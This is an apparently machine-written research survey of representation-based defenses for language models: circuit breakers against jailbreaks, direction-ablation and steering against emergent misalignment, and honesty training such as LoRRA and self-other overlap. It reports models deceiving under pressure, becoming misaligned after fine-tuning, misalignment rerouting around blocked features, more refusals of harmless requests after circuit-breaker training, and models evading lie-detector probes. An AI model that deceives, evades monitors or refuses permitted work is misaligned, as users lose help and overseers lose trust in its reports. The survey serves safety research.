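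1. Collect a harmful set of requests and answers. Zou and colleagues had a model without safety restrictions write these, and removed any that closely resembled the HarmBench requests used for testing.
2. Collect a retain set of text on which the model should not change. Theirs included ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound risky.
3. Keep a frozen copy of the model, and add trainable adapters to the working version.
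4. Run a batch from each set through both versions and record the activations at chosen layers.
5. On the harmful text, penalize the working version if its activations point the same way as the frozen copy's.
6. On the retain text, penalize it if its activations differ from the frozen copy's.
7. Update the adapters to reduce a weighted sum of the two penalties, then repeat from step 4.

If a is the frozen copy's activation and b is the working version's activation on the same text, the two losses are:

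Rerouting: max(0, cos(a, b)), where cos(a, b) = a·b/(‖a‖‖b‖)

Retain: ‖a − b‖

Suppose the frozen copy's activation on a harmful answer is a = (3, 4). Before training, the trained model's activation b is the same, so the cosine is 1. If training moves b to (4, 3), the cosine is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96, and the rerouting loss has barely changed. At b = (4, −3), the vectors are at right angles, so the cosine and the loss are both 0. At (0, −5), the cosine would be −0.8, but the loss would still be 0, so it doesn't push b any further than a right angle. The loss also ignores length, since (40, −30) scores the same as (4, −3). In practice, the activations often became much longer after this training.

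Training concentrates first on disrupting the harmful states and gradually puts more weight on preserving everything else. At step t of T, the rerouting loss has weight α(1 − t/2T) and the retain loss has weight αt/2T. For Llama-3-8B, Zou and colleagues used α = 10 and 150 steps, so the weights began near 10 and 0 and ended at 5 each. They applied the losses at layers 10 and 20, and a run took 20 minutes on one GPU.

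Llama 3 already refuses most harmful requests, so a harmful request followed by a harmful answer may not put it in the same internal state as a successful jailbreak. Zou and colleagues therefore added harmful answers without the requests to the training data. They also put refusals in the retain set, and leaving these refusals out made the model more robust but less capable. They tried the loss from representation misdirection for unlearning, an earlier method that pushes activations toward a fixed random direction, but training with it failed to converge.

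### Results against jailbreaks

The table compares circuit breakers with the original models and, for Mistral-7B, with R2D2. Success rates come from HarmBench's grader, which the researchers checked by hand. The harmless requests are from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

| Measure | Mistral, original | Mistral, R2D2 | Mistral, circuit breakers | Llama 3, original | Llama 3, circuit breakers |
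|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request succeeds | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG succeeds | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR succeeds | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Prefilling succeeds | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Optimized input embeddings succeed | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
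| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Refuses harmless requests | 2.0% | 10.6% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 6.2% |

R2D2 did slightly better than circuit breakers against GCG, the attack it trained on, but gave little protection against PAIR. Circuit breakers, which used no attacks in training, gave some protection against every attack tested. They reduced capability only slightly, although Llama 3 refused nearly three times as many harmless requests as before. However, the researchers used attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set to choose the training settings, and they tested only single-turn conversations. Later evaluations with stronger attacks found circuit breakers less robust than these results suggest.

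The large improvement against prefilling fits the explanation that training disrupts the harmful answer itself. When Zou and colleagues prefilled Llama 3's answer with the opening words of a harmful recipe, the cosine similarity between the original and trained models' activations started to fall sharply while the model was still processing those words. The disruption began at layer 10, the first layer the loss covered.

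Adding suitable examples to both sets extended the method to other settings. Images optimized to make a vision-language model comply with harmful requests succeeded 91.0% of the time before training and 14.3% after. A Llama 3 agent whose answer had to begin with a function call complied with 82% of 100 harmful requests before training and 14% after.

A simpler alternative is to leave the model unchanged and stop it when a probe detects a harmful state. Zou and colleagues trained probes on the same data, checked every token of the response, and replaced the response with a refusal if the probe flagged any token. They set the threshold so that the probes and circuit breakers refused about the same share of harmless requests. Across five tests on Llama 3, attacks succeeded on average 32.6% of the time with no added defense, 9.0% with a linear probe, 6.8% with a small neural network as the probe,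 and 3.1% with circuit breakers. On Mistral, the averages were closer, with 14.3% for the neural probe and 11.2% for circuit breakers, and the neural probe did better on two of the five tests.

The probe provided most of the benefit on both models without changing the weights. But the attackers did not know about the probe or try to evade it, so the results may overstate how well it works. Developers can also combine it with a defense that changes the weights.

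### Removing a direction during fine-tuning

Circuit breakers change a finished model, while other methods try to keep an unwanted trait from developing as a model learns something else. Most experiments with these methods concern emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models also began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as praise for dictators. The fine-tuning data contained none of those questions or answers, so training produced a behavior that was never sampled. The effect mostly disappeared when the data presented the same code as teaching material for a security course, which suggests that the models were learning something about the intent behind the code.

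Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. A developer identifies directions in activation space that correspond to the unwanted concept, then removes them on every forward pass of the fine-tuning. If the columns of U are those directions, at right angles to one another and each of length 1, the activation h becomes:

h′ = h − UUᵀh

ReFAT removes the refusal direction as an attack, whereas CAFT removes a direction to keep fine-tuning from relying on it. Later layers cannot use the removed component to fit the data, and the gradient reaching earlier layers has no component along that direction. If U contains only the direction (1, 0) and the gradient with respect to h′ is (5, 1), earlier layers receive (0, 1). After training, the developer runs the model without removing the direction.

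The original experiments found directions in two ways, using either principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most, or features from a sparse autoencoder. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) lists results for both on a 32-billion-parameter coding model, alongside results for the paper's own method, GRASP.

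| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Insecure code on the training task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP, three passes through the data | 0.0% | 92.3% |

Insecure code counts as success in the last column because the fine-tuning was meant to teach it. The model already wrote insecure code 39.9% of the time before fine-tuning. Measured from that baseline, the two versions of CAFT kept about 83% and 88% of the increase from ordinary fine-tuning.

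GRASP can be used without identifying the unwanted trait. It fine-tunes the model once normally, finds the dominant pattern in each weight matrix's change, and discards that model. It then fine-tunes again from the start, removing that pattern from every gradient. This relies on the trait being consistent across the training examples while the task varies, so that the trait dominates the weight change. When the task is simple or the trait is weak, GRASP could remove part of the task instead.

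In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether the relevant directions exist before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same responses through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the responses were identical, differences in the activations reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf took four main directions from these differences and removed them during fine-tuning on bad advice. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing four random directions left it at 27.5%.

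This is good evidence that the fine-tuning relied on directions the model already had. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, and its score on that task fell from 0.902 to 0. Nadaf could not tell whether the projection removed misalignment specifically or the capacity to play any bad character. The random directions may also have carried much less of the model's ordinary activity, which would make them a weak control.

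CAFT was less effective at reducing the traces that fine-tuning leaves in a model's activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) applied it while fine-tuning three small models on documents about topics such as cake baking, removing five average differences between fine-tuned and original activations at the middle layer. Traces of the training topic shrank modestly but remained substantial in every model. This result is about traces, not harmful behavior, so it doesn't contradict the figures on insecure code, but it does show that removing a few directions at one layer may leave much of what fine-tuning changes.

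### Adding the unwanted direction

Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, does something that at first seems backwards. It adds the unwanted direction during training. The direction is a persona vector, the difference between a model's average activations when it displays a trait and when it does not. To compute one for "evil", a developer has the model answer the same questions under an evil system prompt and a helpful one, and keeps the answers that fit their prompts. If h₊ and h₋ are the average activations over those answers at some layer, the vector e and the altered activation h′ are:

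e = h₊ − h₋

h′ = h + αe

α sets the strength. The developer adds αe on every forward pass during fine-tuning and leaves it out when the model is in use.

A one-dimensional example shows why this can work. Suppose harmful training data is easiest to fit when the activation along the evil direction is 4, and the loss is (w + s − 4)², where w is what the model's weights contribute and s is what the developer adds. Before training, w is 0. With s = 0, training raises w to 4, and the finished model has the trait. With s = 4, the loss is already zero, so w stays at 0 and the trait disappears when the developer removes s. Adding 5 would push w down to −1. Subtracting 4 would push w up to 8, making the finished model worse than if the developer had done nothing. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the same basic explanation, that the model does not need to shift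 in that direction to fit the data when the vector is added.

Subtracting may also cause harm in practice. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from a misaligned persona during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. The experiment used one run per condition. A real network also has many directions in which to fit its data, so it may not compensate as neatly as the example suggests.

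Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested preventative steering on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with α = 5. They fine-tuned the model on four sets of subtly harmful responses, then asked it general questions. The last two columns show how often the model gave harmful responses in the field it was fine-tuned on.

| Training data | General questions, no defense | General questions, steering | Same field, no defense | Same field, steering |
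|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01% | 0.08% | 51.60% | 51.28% |
| Legal | 25.29% | 1.00% | 22.73% | 3.93% |
| Medical | 19.75% | 0.17% | 51.73% | 29.67% |
| Security | 26.25% | 1.75% | 16.83% | 6.17% |

Steering reduced misalignment on general questions by an average of 96.6% and made the answers more coherent. On three of the four datasets, it also kept the model from fully learning the harmful task, but few developers would mind because that task was giving bad advice. Steering did not prevent the model from learning two harmless tasks, answering questions in Faroese and doing algebra with redefined symbols.

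Adding the evil vector during training failed with reinforcement learning. On arithmetic word problems, reinforcement learning without the vector raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 66% to 91%. With the vector, accuracy stayed at 66% at α = 1 and fell to 38% at α = 5. This may be because the model writes its own responses during reinforcement learning while the vector distorts its activations, whereas the responses in supervised fine-tuning are fixed.

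Kaczér and colleagues also tried a representation penalty that does not target a particular trait. It penalizes the squared distance between the original and fine-tuned activations at every fifth layer, and at the strength they chose, it had almost no effect on misalignment. Mixing 5% ordinary, harmless conversations into the training data worked nearly as well as steering, reducing misalignment by 94.3% without impairing the narrow task. They excluded refusals and chose conversations to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did. Carefully chosen training data is simpler to use than methods that change activations, so it is a useful baseline for evaluating them.

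### The shared-representation assumption

All these methods assume that behavior missing from the examples uses the same internal representation as the behavior in them. For instance, blocking the direction behind harmful answers about chemistry will also affect harmful answers about fraud if they rely on the same direction, but not if they rely on an unrelated one.

Blocking a direction only partly removes other directions that overlap with it. If a behavior depends on a direction at an angle θ to the blocked one, projection leaves sin θ of that direction's length, which is 87% at 60 degrees and 50% at 30 degrees. The model may still be able to use what remains to produce the behavior.

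Nadaf measured the overlap between the reckless-speaker directions from four fields, including code and sports, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average was 0.513, compared with about 0.0008 for random directions, so the directions are clearly related but not the same. Zou and colleagues found a similar partial overlap between categories of harm. They divided their harmful examples into six categories and trained a separate model on each. Every model resisted requests in its own category well, but its resistance to requests in another category depended largely on how similar the two categories were. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities carried over to other categories better than training on cybercrime.

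Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested the assumption across training tasks. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a copy that had become misaligned after training on bad financial advice, using a sparse autoencoder at layer 20. They looked for features that increased misalignment when strengthened in the original model and reduced it when weakened in the misaligned one, allowing for features that worked in reverse. They kept 20 of these. During new fine-tuning, they added a penalty for each feature that had risen with misalignment:

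max(0, z − z₀)²

Here z is the feature's activation in the model being trained and z₀ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original. For features whose activation had fallen with misalignment, z and z₀ are swapped. The penalty is zero unless a feature's activation moves in the harmful direction.

Penalizing the features found with financial advice also reduced misalignment from other training data. At one penalty strength, misalignment fell by an average of 93% across six kinds of harmful training data. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by 4.14%. Penalizing random features did not have this effect on misalignment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also found that their method balanced safety and task performance better than preventative steering or a KL penalty did.

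What counts as training determines whether these experiments test unseen inputs or unseen behaviors. In methods that act on chosen directions, the examples used to find the directions should count as training, because the developer learns from them how the model represents the bad behavior.

| Experiment | Information used to find the harmful state | Test | Did the protection carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
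| Circuit breakers on new jailbreaks | Harmful requests and answers | Unseen input | Mostly, in the original tests |
| Circuit breakers on other categories of harm | Harmful answers from one category | Unseen behavior, if each category counts separately | Depended on similarity |
| CAFT on insecure code | Directions labeled as misaligned | Unseen input | Largely with one version, partly with the other |
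| GRASP on insecure code | Weight changes from training on the code | Unseen behavior | Yes |
| Nadaf's projection | Descriptions of reckless and cautious speakers | Unseen behavior | Yes, but the narrow task was lost |
| Preventative steering | Answers written under an evil prompt | Unseen input | Yes in supervised training |
| BLOCK-EM | Answers from a misaligned model | Unseen input | Yes at first |

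GRASP and Nadaf's projection have the most encouraging results on unseen behaviors, but in both cases the material used to find the directions contained useful clues about those behaviors. GRASP's training data included malicious code, and Nadaf's prompts described the speaker as dangerous. Neither experiment tested a behavior with no apparent connection to that material.

### New routes around a blocked representation

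Even when a behavior initially relies on the blocked representation, further training can shift it to other representations. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's main results came from a single pass through the data. When they trained for more passes, misalignment gradually returned despite strong penalties.

The researchers first suspected the layers after layer 20, which the penalty does not reach, but misalignment returned even when they froze those layers. They then ran the misaligned model and, for each token it generated, replaced its layer 20 activations with those of the original model. This eliminated the misaligned answers, so the harmful information was still passing through layer 20. A new search found other features there that could control the behavior. Penalizing both the old and new features kept misalignment lower during longer training.

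Gilligan-Lee and colleagues saw something similar when they used labeled answers to find a direction and removed it from the gradients. Misalignment was 0.6% after one pass through the data and 3.3% after two, close to the 4.0% from ordinary fine-tuning. GRASP, which took its directions from the weight changes, kept misalignment at zero for three passes. Nadaf found that removing the reckless-speaker directions from the activations prevented misalignment, but removing them from the weight gradients left it at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the intervention. The directions that represent a trait in the activations may therefore differ from those along which training changes the weights to produce it.

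Removing directions from the activations may be harder to get around than penalizing them, because the model cannot keep using them while incurring only a small penalty. In Nadaf's experiment, misalignment did not return during a second pass. But removing the directions from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. The rest may have reached the output by other routes, or removing directions after training may simply be a weaker intervention. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations. Even if a trait needs a direction to develop, removing that direction later may not remove the trait.

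These settings also differ in where the pressure to get around the block comes from. In the emergent misalignment experiments, every batch trains the model to produce harmful advice or insecure code, so any unblocked way of producing it lowers the loss. Circuit breaker training doesn't reward harmful outputs. The pressure comes from attackers, who can keep searching for a prompt that produces the harmful answer through an internal state the training did not cover.

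## Training for honesty by changing internal representations

Training data for honesty is harder to collect than training data for refusing harmful requests. A developer can identify bomb-making instructions as harmful by reading them, but the same false sentence can be a lie or an honest mistake, depending on what the model represents internally.

### Why text labels miss dishonesty

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra. The answer the model represents as true and the answer it outputs can each be correct or incorrect, which gives four cases.

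| Model represents | Model says | Honest? | Fact-checker's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | Yes | Correct |
| Canberra | Sydney | No | Wrong |
| Sydney | Sydney | Yes | Wrong |
| Sydney | Canberra | No | Correct |

Training on the fact-checker's verdicts penalizes an honest mistake and rewards a lie that happens to be true. It can also reduce the number of false statements by teaching the model more facts, which may leave its tendency to lie unchanged.

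*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately by comparing what models say under pressure with their answers to neutral questions. Each of its 1,500 examples includes a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate a fact, for instance while drafting a press statement. The researchers also ask about the fact neutrally, three times directly and, for yes-or-no facts, twice more through related questions. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief, and contradicting them under pressure counts as a lie. If they disagree, the model has no clear belief, so nothing it says about that fact counts as a lie.

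A language model does the sorting, and its labels matched human labels on 86.4% of the 150 examples that the researchers checked. However, the method infers beliefs from answers, so a model that gave the same false answer to every neutral question would be classified as sincerely mistaken.

Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). Better scores on a factual accuracy test are therefore weak evidence that a model has become more honest.

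### Moving activations toward an honest target

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to train for honesty through activations. They first looked for a direction that represents honesty. Some of them later developed circuit breakers.

The researchers gave a model true statements to repeat, telling it to pretend to be an honest person in one version of the prompt and a dishonest person in the other. They then took the differences between the two sets of activations and used principal component analysis to find their main direction. The paper calls this procedure linear artificial tomography (LAT). It is unrelated to latent adversarial training, which has the same abbreviation.

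The direction distinguished honest from dishonest instructions in over 90% of new examples. Adding it to the activations made a model tell the truth in cases where it had lied, and subtracting it made an honest model lie. But the direction doesn't represent lying alone, because it also responded to hallucinations and to passages in which the model only discussed the consequences of lying.

To make the change permanent, Zou and colleagues developed low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA). It starts with an ordinary instruction and answer, x, and makes two more versions by adding "Give a truthful answer" (x⁺) or "Give an untruthful answer" (x⁻) to the instruction. The answer is the same in all three. If h is the frozen model's activation at some layer and h′ is that of the model in training, the loss is:

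v = h(x⁺) − h(x⁻)

Loss = ‖h′(x) − (h(x) + αv)‖

The loss covers only the answer tokens and is summed over several layers. Training changes low-rank adapters on the attention weights so that the model, without any special instruction, acts as if it had been strongly instructed to be truthful. The general form of the loss can also include the fixed direction from the earlier procedure, but its weight was zero in the honesty experiments.

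Zou and colleagues set α to 5, which puts the target well beyond any activation that the instructions produce. Suppose h(x) = (1, 0), h(x⁺) = (1, 0.4) and h(x⁻) = (1, −0.2). Then v = (0, 0.6) and the target is (1, 3). This is more than seven times as far along the second axis as the truthful instruction moved the model. Training therefore assumes that the direction keeps its meaning far outside the range in which the researchers measured it. It also relies on the shared-representation assumption, here that a model told to lie uses the same internal states as one that lies without being told to.

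Training took 40 to 80 steps on general instructions and included no untruthful answers. By this report's definitions, the experiment therefore tests unseen behavior, although the instruction names the behavior to avoid.

### Gains in accuracy and gains in honesty

Zou and colleagues tested the method on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The model is right if it gives the single correct answer the highest probability. Ren and colleagues later tested LoRRA on MASK, along with a system prompt instructing the model to be honest.

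| Model | TruthfulQA, original | TruthfulQA, LoRRA | MASK honesty, LoRRA | MASK honesty, system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 31.0% | 42.3% | +6.6% | +12.2% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 35.9% | 47.5% | +13.1% | +8.8% |

Zou and colleagues regarded the improvement on TruthfulQA as a gain in honesty. Their main evidence was that a classifier reading the smaller model's activations picked the correct answer 55% to 59% of the time, while the model itself selected it only 31% of the time. They concluded that the model often represented the correct answer internally but gave a different one.

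The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Activations can contain information about the truth that doesn't affect the answer, and a model trained on internet text may assign a high probability to a misconception simply because people often repeat it. Calling this a lie would require showing that the model consistently treats the misconception as false elsewhere, which MASK is designed to test.

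Other details suggest that some of the gain was in accuracy. During training, the 13-billion-parameter model also improved on ordinary science questions, where there is less reason to think it was hiding the answer. The researchers chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on a set of such questions. The training also contrasted truthful answers with untruthful ones, and a model can represent that difference as one between correct and incorrect answers rather than between sincere and insincere ones.

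The MASK results are better evidence, but they are mixed. TruthfulQA scores rose by about 11 points on both models, but the honesty gain was twice as large on the bigger one. On the smaller model, adding a sentence to the system prompt worked better than changing the weights. The models still lied with either intervention.

MASK's honesty score is the share of examples on which the model does not lie, including those where it evades the question or has no clear belief. If a model lied on 50 of 100 examples and training turned 10 of those lies into evasions, its score would rise from 50% to 60% with no additional honest answers. The reported gains don't show how much of the improvement came from more honest answers.

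### Self-other overlap

*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, December 2024) describes a method that trains a model to have similar activations whether a prompt is about itself or about someone else. The method uses no instructions about honesty. It is based on the idea that deceiving someone requires treating that person differently from oneself. This idea came from research on empathy, in which people who perform extreme acts of altruism show more overlap between their neural responses to their own distress and to other people's.

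The training data consists of paired prompts. In one pair, the first prompt gives the model the goal of stealing an item and begins a sentence about which room the model would suggest to itself. The second gives Bob this goal and begins a sentence about which room the model would suggest to Bob. The researchers filled in three such templates with different items. None of the prompts includes an answer.

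The model processes both prompts, and the loss is the average squared difference between the resulting activations at one layer:

Loss = (1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²

Here a and b are the attention outputs for the prompts about self and other, each a list of n numbers. If a = (2, 0) and b = (0, 2), the loss is (4 + 4)/2 = 4. It falls to zero if both become (1, 1).

The training is intended to make the model treat Bob's request as it would its own and point him to the right room. But the loss is symmetric, so it doesn't favor making the response to Bob more honest over making the model's suggestions to itself less honest. The loss would also be zero if the model produced the same uninformative activation for every prompt. Only experiments can show which of these happens.

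In the main test, the model is in a house with a burglar named Bob. One room contains a cheap item, another an expensive one, and only the model knows which is which. The prompt gives the model the goal of stealing the expensive item and keeping others from stealing it. Bob asks where the expensive item is, and the model has to recommend a room. Recommending the room with the cheap item counts as deception.

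Carauleanu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-27B and CalmeRys-78B with five random seeds each, and tested each of the 15 models on 250 versions of the scenario. The items and rooms in the test didn't appear in training. The training runs took about 65 minutes in total on one GPU. The table gives averages over the five seeds. Its first seven rows show rates of deceptive answers.

| Test | Mistral, before | Mistral, after | Gemma, before | Gemma, after | CalmeRys, before | CalmeRys, after |
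|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 73.6% | 17.3% | 100% | 9.4% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Burglar has another name | 86.4% | 10.2% | 100% | 6.0% | 100% | 1.7% |
| No mention of stealing in the goals | 66.0% | 22.5% | 100% | 20.2% | 100% | 0.7% |
| "Mention" a room instead of "recommend" | 53.6% | 2.2% | 97.6% | 1.8% | 100% | 1.4% |
| Average over all seven rewordings | 56.7% | 12.4% | 98.4% | 9.9% | 100% | 0.8% |
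| Treasure hunt | 100% | 99.7% | 100% | 0% | 99.6% | 0% |
| Escape room | 98.8% | 59.2% | 98.8% | 6.6% | 100% | 0.5% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 7.26 | 7.30 | 8.81 | 8.40 | 8.96 | 8.50 |

Asking the models to be honest with Bob had almost no effect on the main scenario, so the reduction is large by comparison. MT-Bench scores, which measure conversation quality, did not fall for Mistral and fell by less than half a point for the two larger models. Gemma's results varied considerably between seeds, with a standard deviation of 7.1 points on the main scenario.

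The method also worked in a small reinforcement learning environment, where one simulated agent earned a reward for luring another to a false goal. After training with a version of the overlap loss, the first agent behaved much like one that had never had a reason to deceive, even though it could still earn the reward for deception.

### How far the training prompts were from the tests

Self-other overlap uses no deceptive answers in training, so these are tests of unseen behavior, but they are very close to the training data. One training prompt is about stealing and includes the question of which room the model would recommend if it "were required to recommend one room to Bob". The main scenario is also about stealing and includes the same question, with "had to" in place of "were required to". The seven rewordings change the name, the goal and the verb, alone and in combination, but not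 the situation.

The treasure hunt and escape room differ more from the burglar story, although they still involve Bob and a choice between two rooms. Deception nearly disappeared in Gemma and CalmeRys, but in Mistral it hardly changed in the treasure hunt and stayed above half in the escape room. Mistral, the small model, seems to have learned something tied to the burglar story. The larger models learned something broader, but the experiments don't show what.

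The models may have learned to name the room containing the valuable item. The honest answer in all these scenarios is the room with the expensive object or the key, so a model with that habit would score perfectly without being any more honest. A simple control would be a scenario in which Bob wants the cheap item and the model has a reason to hide it.

Mistral's sample answers give another reason for caution. After training, the model directed Bob to the room with an expensive espresso machine, which counts as honest, but added that the plastic fork in the other room was a decoy to mislead people, a detail that was not in the prompt. The scoring recorded only which room the model chose, so it would miss any new falsehoods in the explanation.

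With only two rooms to choose from, a model answering at random would produce "deception" half the time, and the original Mistral was near or below that rate on several rewordings. The format also doesn't account for a model that declines to tell a burglar where the valuables are, which would be honest and arguably better than either answer.

The prompts in these scenarios state the relevant facts, so there is little doubt about what the model represents as true. But they also give the model a role with a motive to deceive, and Ren and colleagues left obvious role-play out of MASK because it may not trigger genuine deceit. Testing models on MASK before and after self-other overlap training would show whether the effect extends beyond these scenarios.

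### Whether a model still needs to tell self from other

The main objection to self-other overlap is that it reduces the distinction between self and other, which many tasks depend on. A model helping with a negotiation has to keep track of what its client knows and the other side doesn't. A tutor has to recognize when a student believes something false.

Carauleanu and colleagues raised this problem themselves. In the reinforcement learning experiment, they added a loss term that kept the agent's movements close to its earlier ones. For the language models, they relied on changing only one layer's output and using task-specific prompts. They expect larger experiments to add a term that protects capability.

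They also tested the distinction directly with a "Perspectives" scenario, in which the model and Bob have each seen the same kind of object in a different room, and the model has to say where Bob thinks it is. Mistral and Gemma answered correctly every time, before and after training. CalmeRys's accuracy fell from 100% to 95.2%. This is good evidence that the models did not entirely confuse themselves with Bob, but the question is easy and the training did nothing to protect the distinction. Harder tests, in which people hold several conflicting beliefs, would be more likely to detect a partial loss.

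The overlap measurements complicate the explanation for the results. Averaged over the MLP layers, the difference between activations for self and other fell from 0.107 to 0.078 on Mistral and from 0.593 to 0.315 on CalmeRys. On Gemma it stayed at 0.527, although deception fell by over 90 points. The researchers then measured Gemma's attention layers, where the difference had fallen from 11 to 7.67. Attention layers may be the right place to measure, since the loss acts on attention output, but the researchers chose them after seeing the MLP result, so the drop is weaker evidence for the theory.

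The researchers also considered that a model might come to deceive itself and state falsehoods sincerely, but they argued that false beliefs would probably hurt its performance. The pressure against false beliefs would be weak where those beliefs rarely affect a task, and the loss for the language models does not measure performance at all. All these results come from AE Studio, the company where the researchers developed the method, so replication by another group would add considerably to the evidence.

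### Training on the outcome of a conversation

Developers can also penalize deception based on its effects rather than on the model's activations. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had two language models talk to each other as a house seller and a buyer. The seller tried to persuade the buyer to visit the house, and its prompt listed the house's true features.

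Their measure, belief misalignment, is how much further from the truth the buyer's beliefs are after the conversation than before it. If φ is the list of true features, b₀ and bₙ are the buyer's beliefs at the start and the end, and n is the number of things the seller said, it is:

(‖φ − bₙ‖₁ − ‖φ − b₀‖₁)/n

The norm adds up the errors over all features, and a language model estimates the buyer's beliefs. On 60 conversations that people also rated for deceptiveness, belief misalignment had a correlation of 0.79 with the human ratings, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements. Belief misalignment can register misleading omissions, which MASK does not measure.

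The measure can also hide lies, because true statements can offset false ones. Suppose a buyer starts with a belief of 0.5 about each of a house's five features, for a total error of 2.5. The seller describes three features truthfully and two falsely, and the buyer believes everything. The total error is now 2, so the measure is (2 − 2.5)/5 = −0.1, which is better than the 0 for a seller who revealed nothing.

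Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in several ways, using the measure as the reward. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, reduced misalignment the most. They rescaled the measure to run from 0 to 1 for the results below.

| Model | Success at the seller's task | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before instruction tuning | 0.52 | 0.42 |
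| Llama 8B, standard instruction-tuned version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama 70B, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 27B, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Llama 8B, supervised training on filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Llama 8B, PPO | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The headline 77.6% reduction compares PPO with the standard instruction-tuned model. Compared with the model that training started from, the reduction is about 74%. The PPO-trained seller was also about a quarter less successful than the instruction-tuned one. Supervised training on filtered conversations removed about 40% of the original misalignment without reducing task success, which some developers may prefer.

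This experiment tested a kind of behavior that training had already sampled. Training penalized conversations in which the seller misled the buyer, and the researchers then evaluated the model on new conversations of the same type with the same measure. The result shows that reinforcement learning can reduce deception that it samples and can score. The experiment did not test whether this would extend to a different kind of lie, or to one that the model estimating the buyer's beliefs failed to detect. Self-other overlap faced a harder test in one respect, because its training included no deceptive answers, but its scenarios were simpler. The two methods have not been evaluated on a common test, so they cannot be compared directly.

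### What a test of LAT on dishonesty would require

A limited search found no experiment that trained a model with latent adversarial training (LAT) and then measured whether it lied. The closest result is from Le and colleagues, whose personality statements included some about sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. They reported two TruthfulQA scores: the share of questions on which the model preferred the correct answer, and the total probability it gave to true answers. For Llama 3, the first score was 37.0% originally, 33.2% after LAT for refusing harmful requests, and 38.1% after their own method. The second was 52.4%, 56.6% and 57.4%, respectively. LAT lowered the first score and raised the second, but both measure accuracy rather than lying.

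A direct test could build on the targeted version of LAT that Sheshadri and colleagues used against jailbreaks:

1. Ask the model neutral questions and keep those that it answers consistently.
2. For each question, write one response that agrees with the model's own answer and one that contradicts it.
3. Train the model with an attack that pushes it toward the contradicting response and an update that restores the agreeing one.
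4. Test it with pressure prompts that were not in the training data.
5. Repeat the neutral questions to check whether the model's beliefs have changed.

The responses in step 2 have to depend on the model. If a developer took them from an encyclopedia instead, training would push the model to assert something it represents as false whenever it was wrong about a question. The same dataset could therefore train one model to be honest and another to be dishonest.

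If the attack perturbs an early layer, it could make the model represent Sydney as Australia's capital instead of making it lie about Canberra. The update would then train the model to say "Canberra" while representing Sydney as the capital, which makes its recall of facts more robust but trains it to be dishonest. To detect this, an experimenter could keep the perturbation in place and ask related questions, such as which city the Australian parliament meets in. If those answers change too, the attack has probably altered the belief.

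The study would need to report lies, honest answers and evasions separately. LAT can make models refuse harmless requests, and because MASK does not count evasions as lies, a model that became less willing to answer would appear more honest. The study should also include a version trained on the same responses without perturbations, one trained with random perturbations of the same size, and one only instructed to be honest, since that instruction beat LoRRA on the smaller Llama model.

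Testing the model on new pressure prompts would test unseen inputs but not unseen behavior, because training would include examples of lies. To test unseen behavior, the experimenter would have to leave a whole kind of lie out of training. For example, they could train on false statements about geography and test whether the model admits to a mistake it made earlier in a task.

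## Using a lie detector as a training signal

A lie detector can be used to train for honesty more directly than self-other overlap, which changes a model's activations without establishing which of its answers are lies. A probe trained on known lies can score each answer, and training can then penalize the answers it flags. But a model can avoid that penalty either by telling the truth or by telling lies the probe misses.

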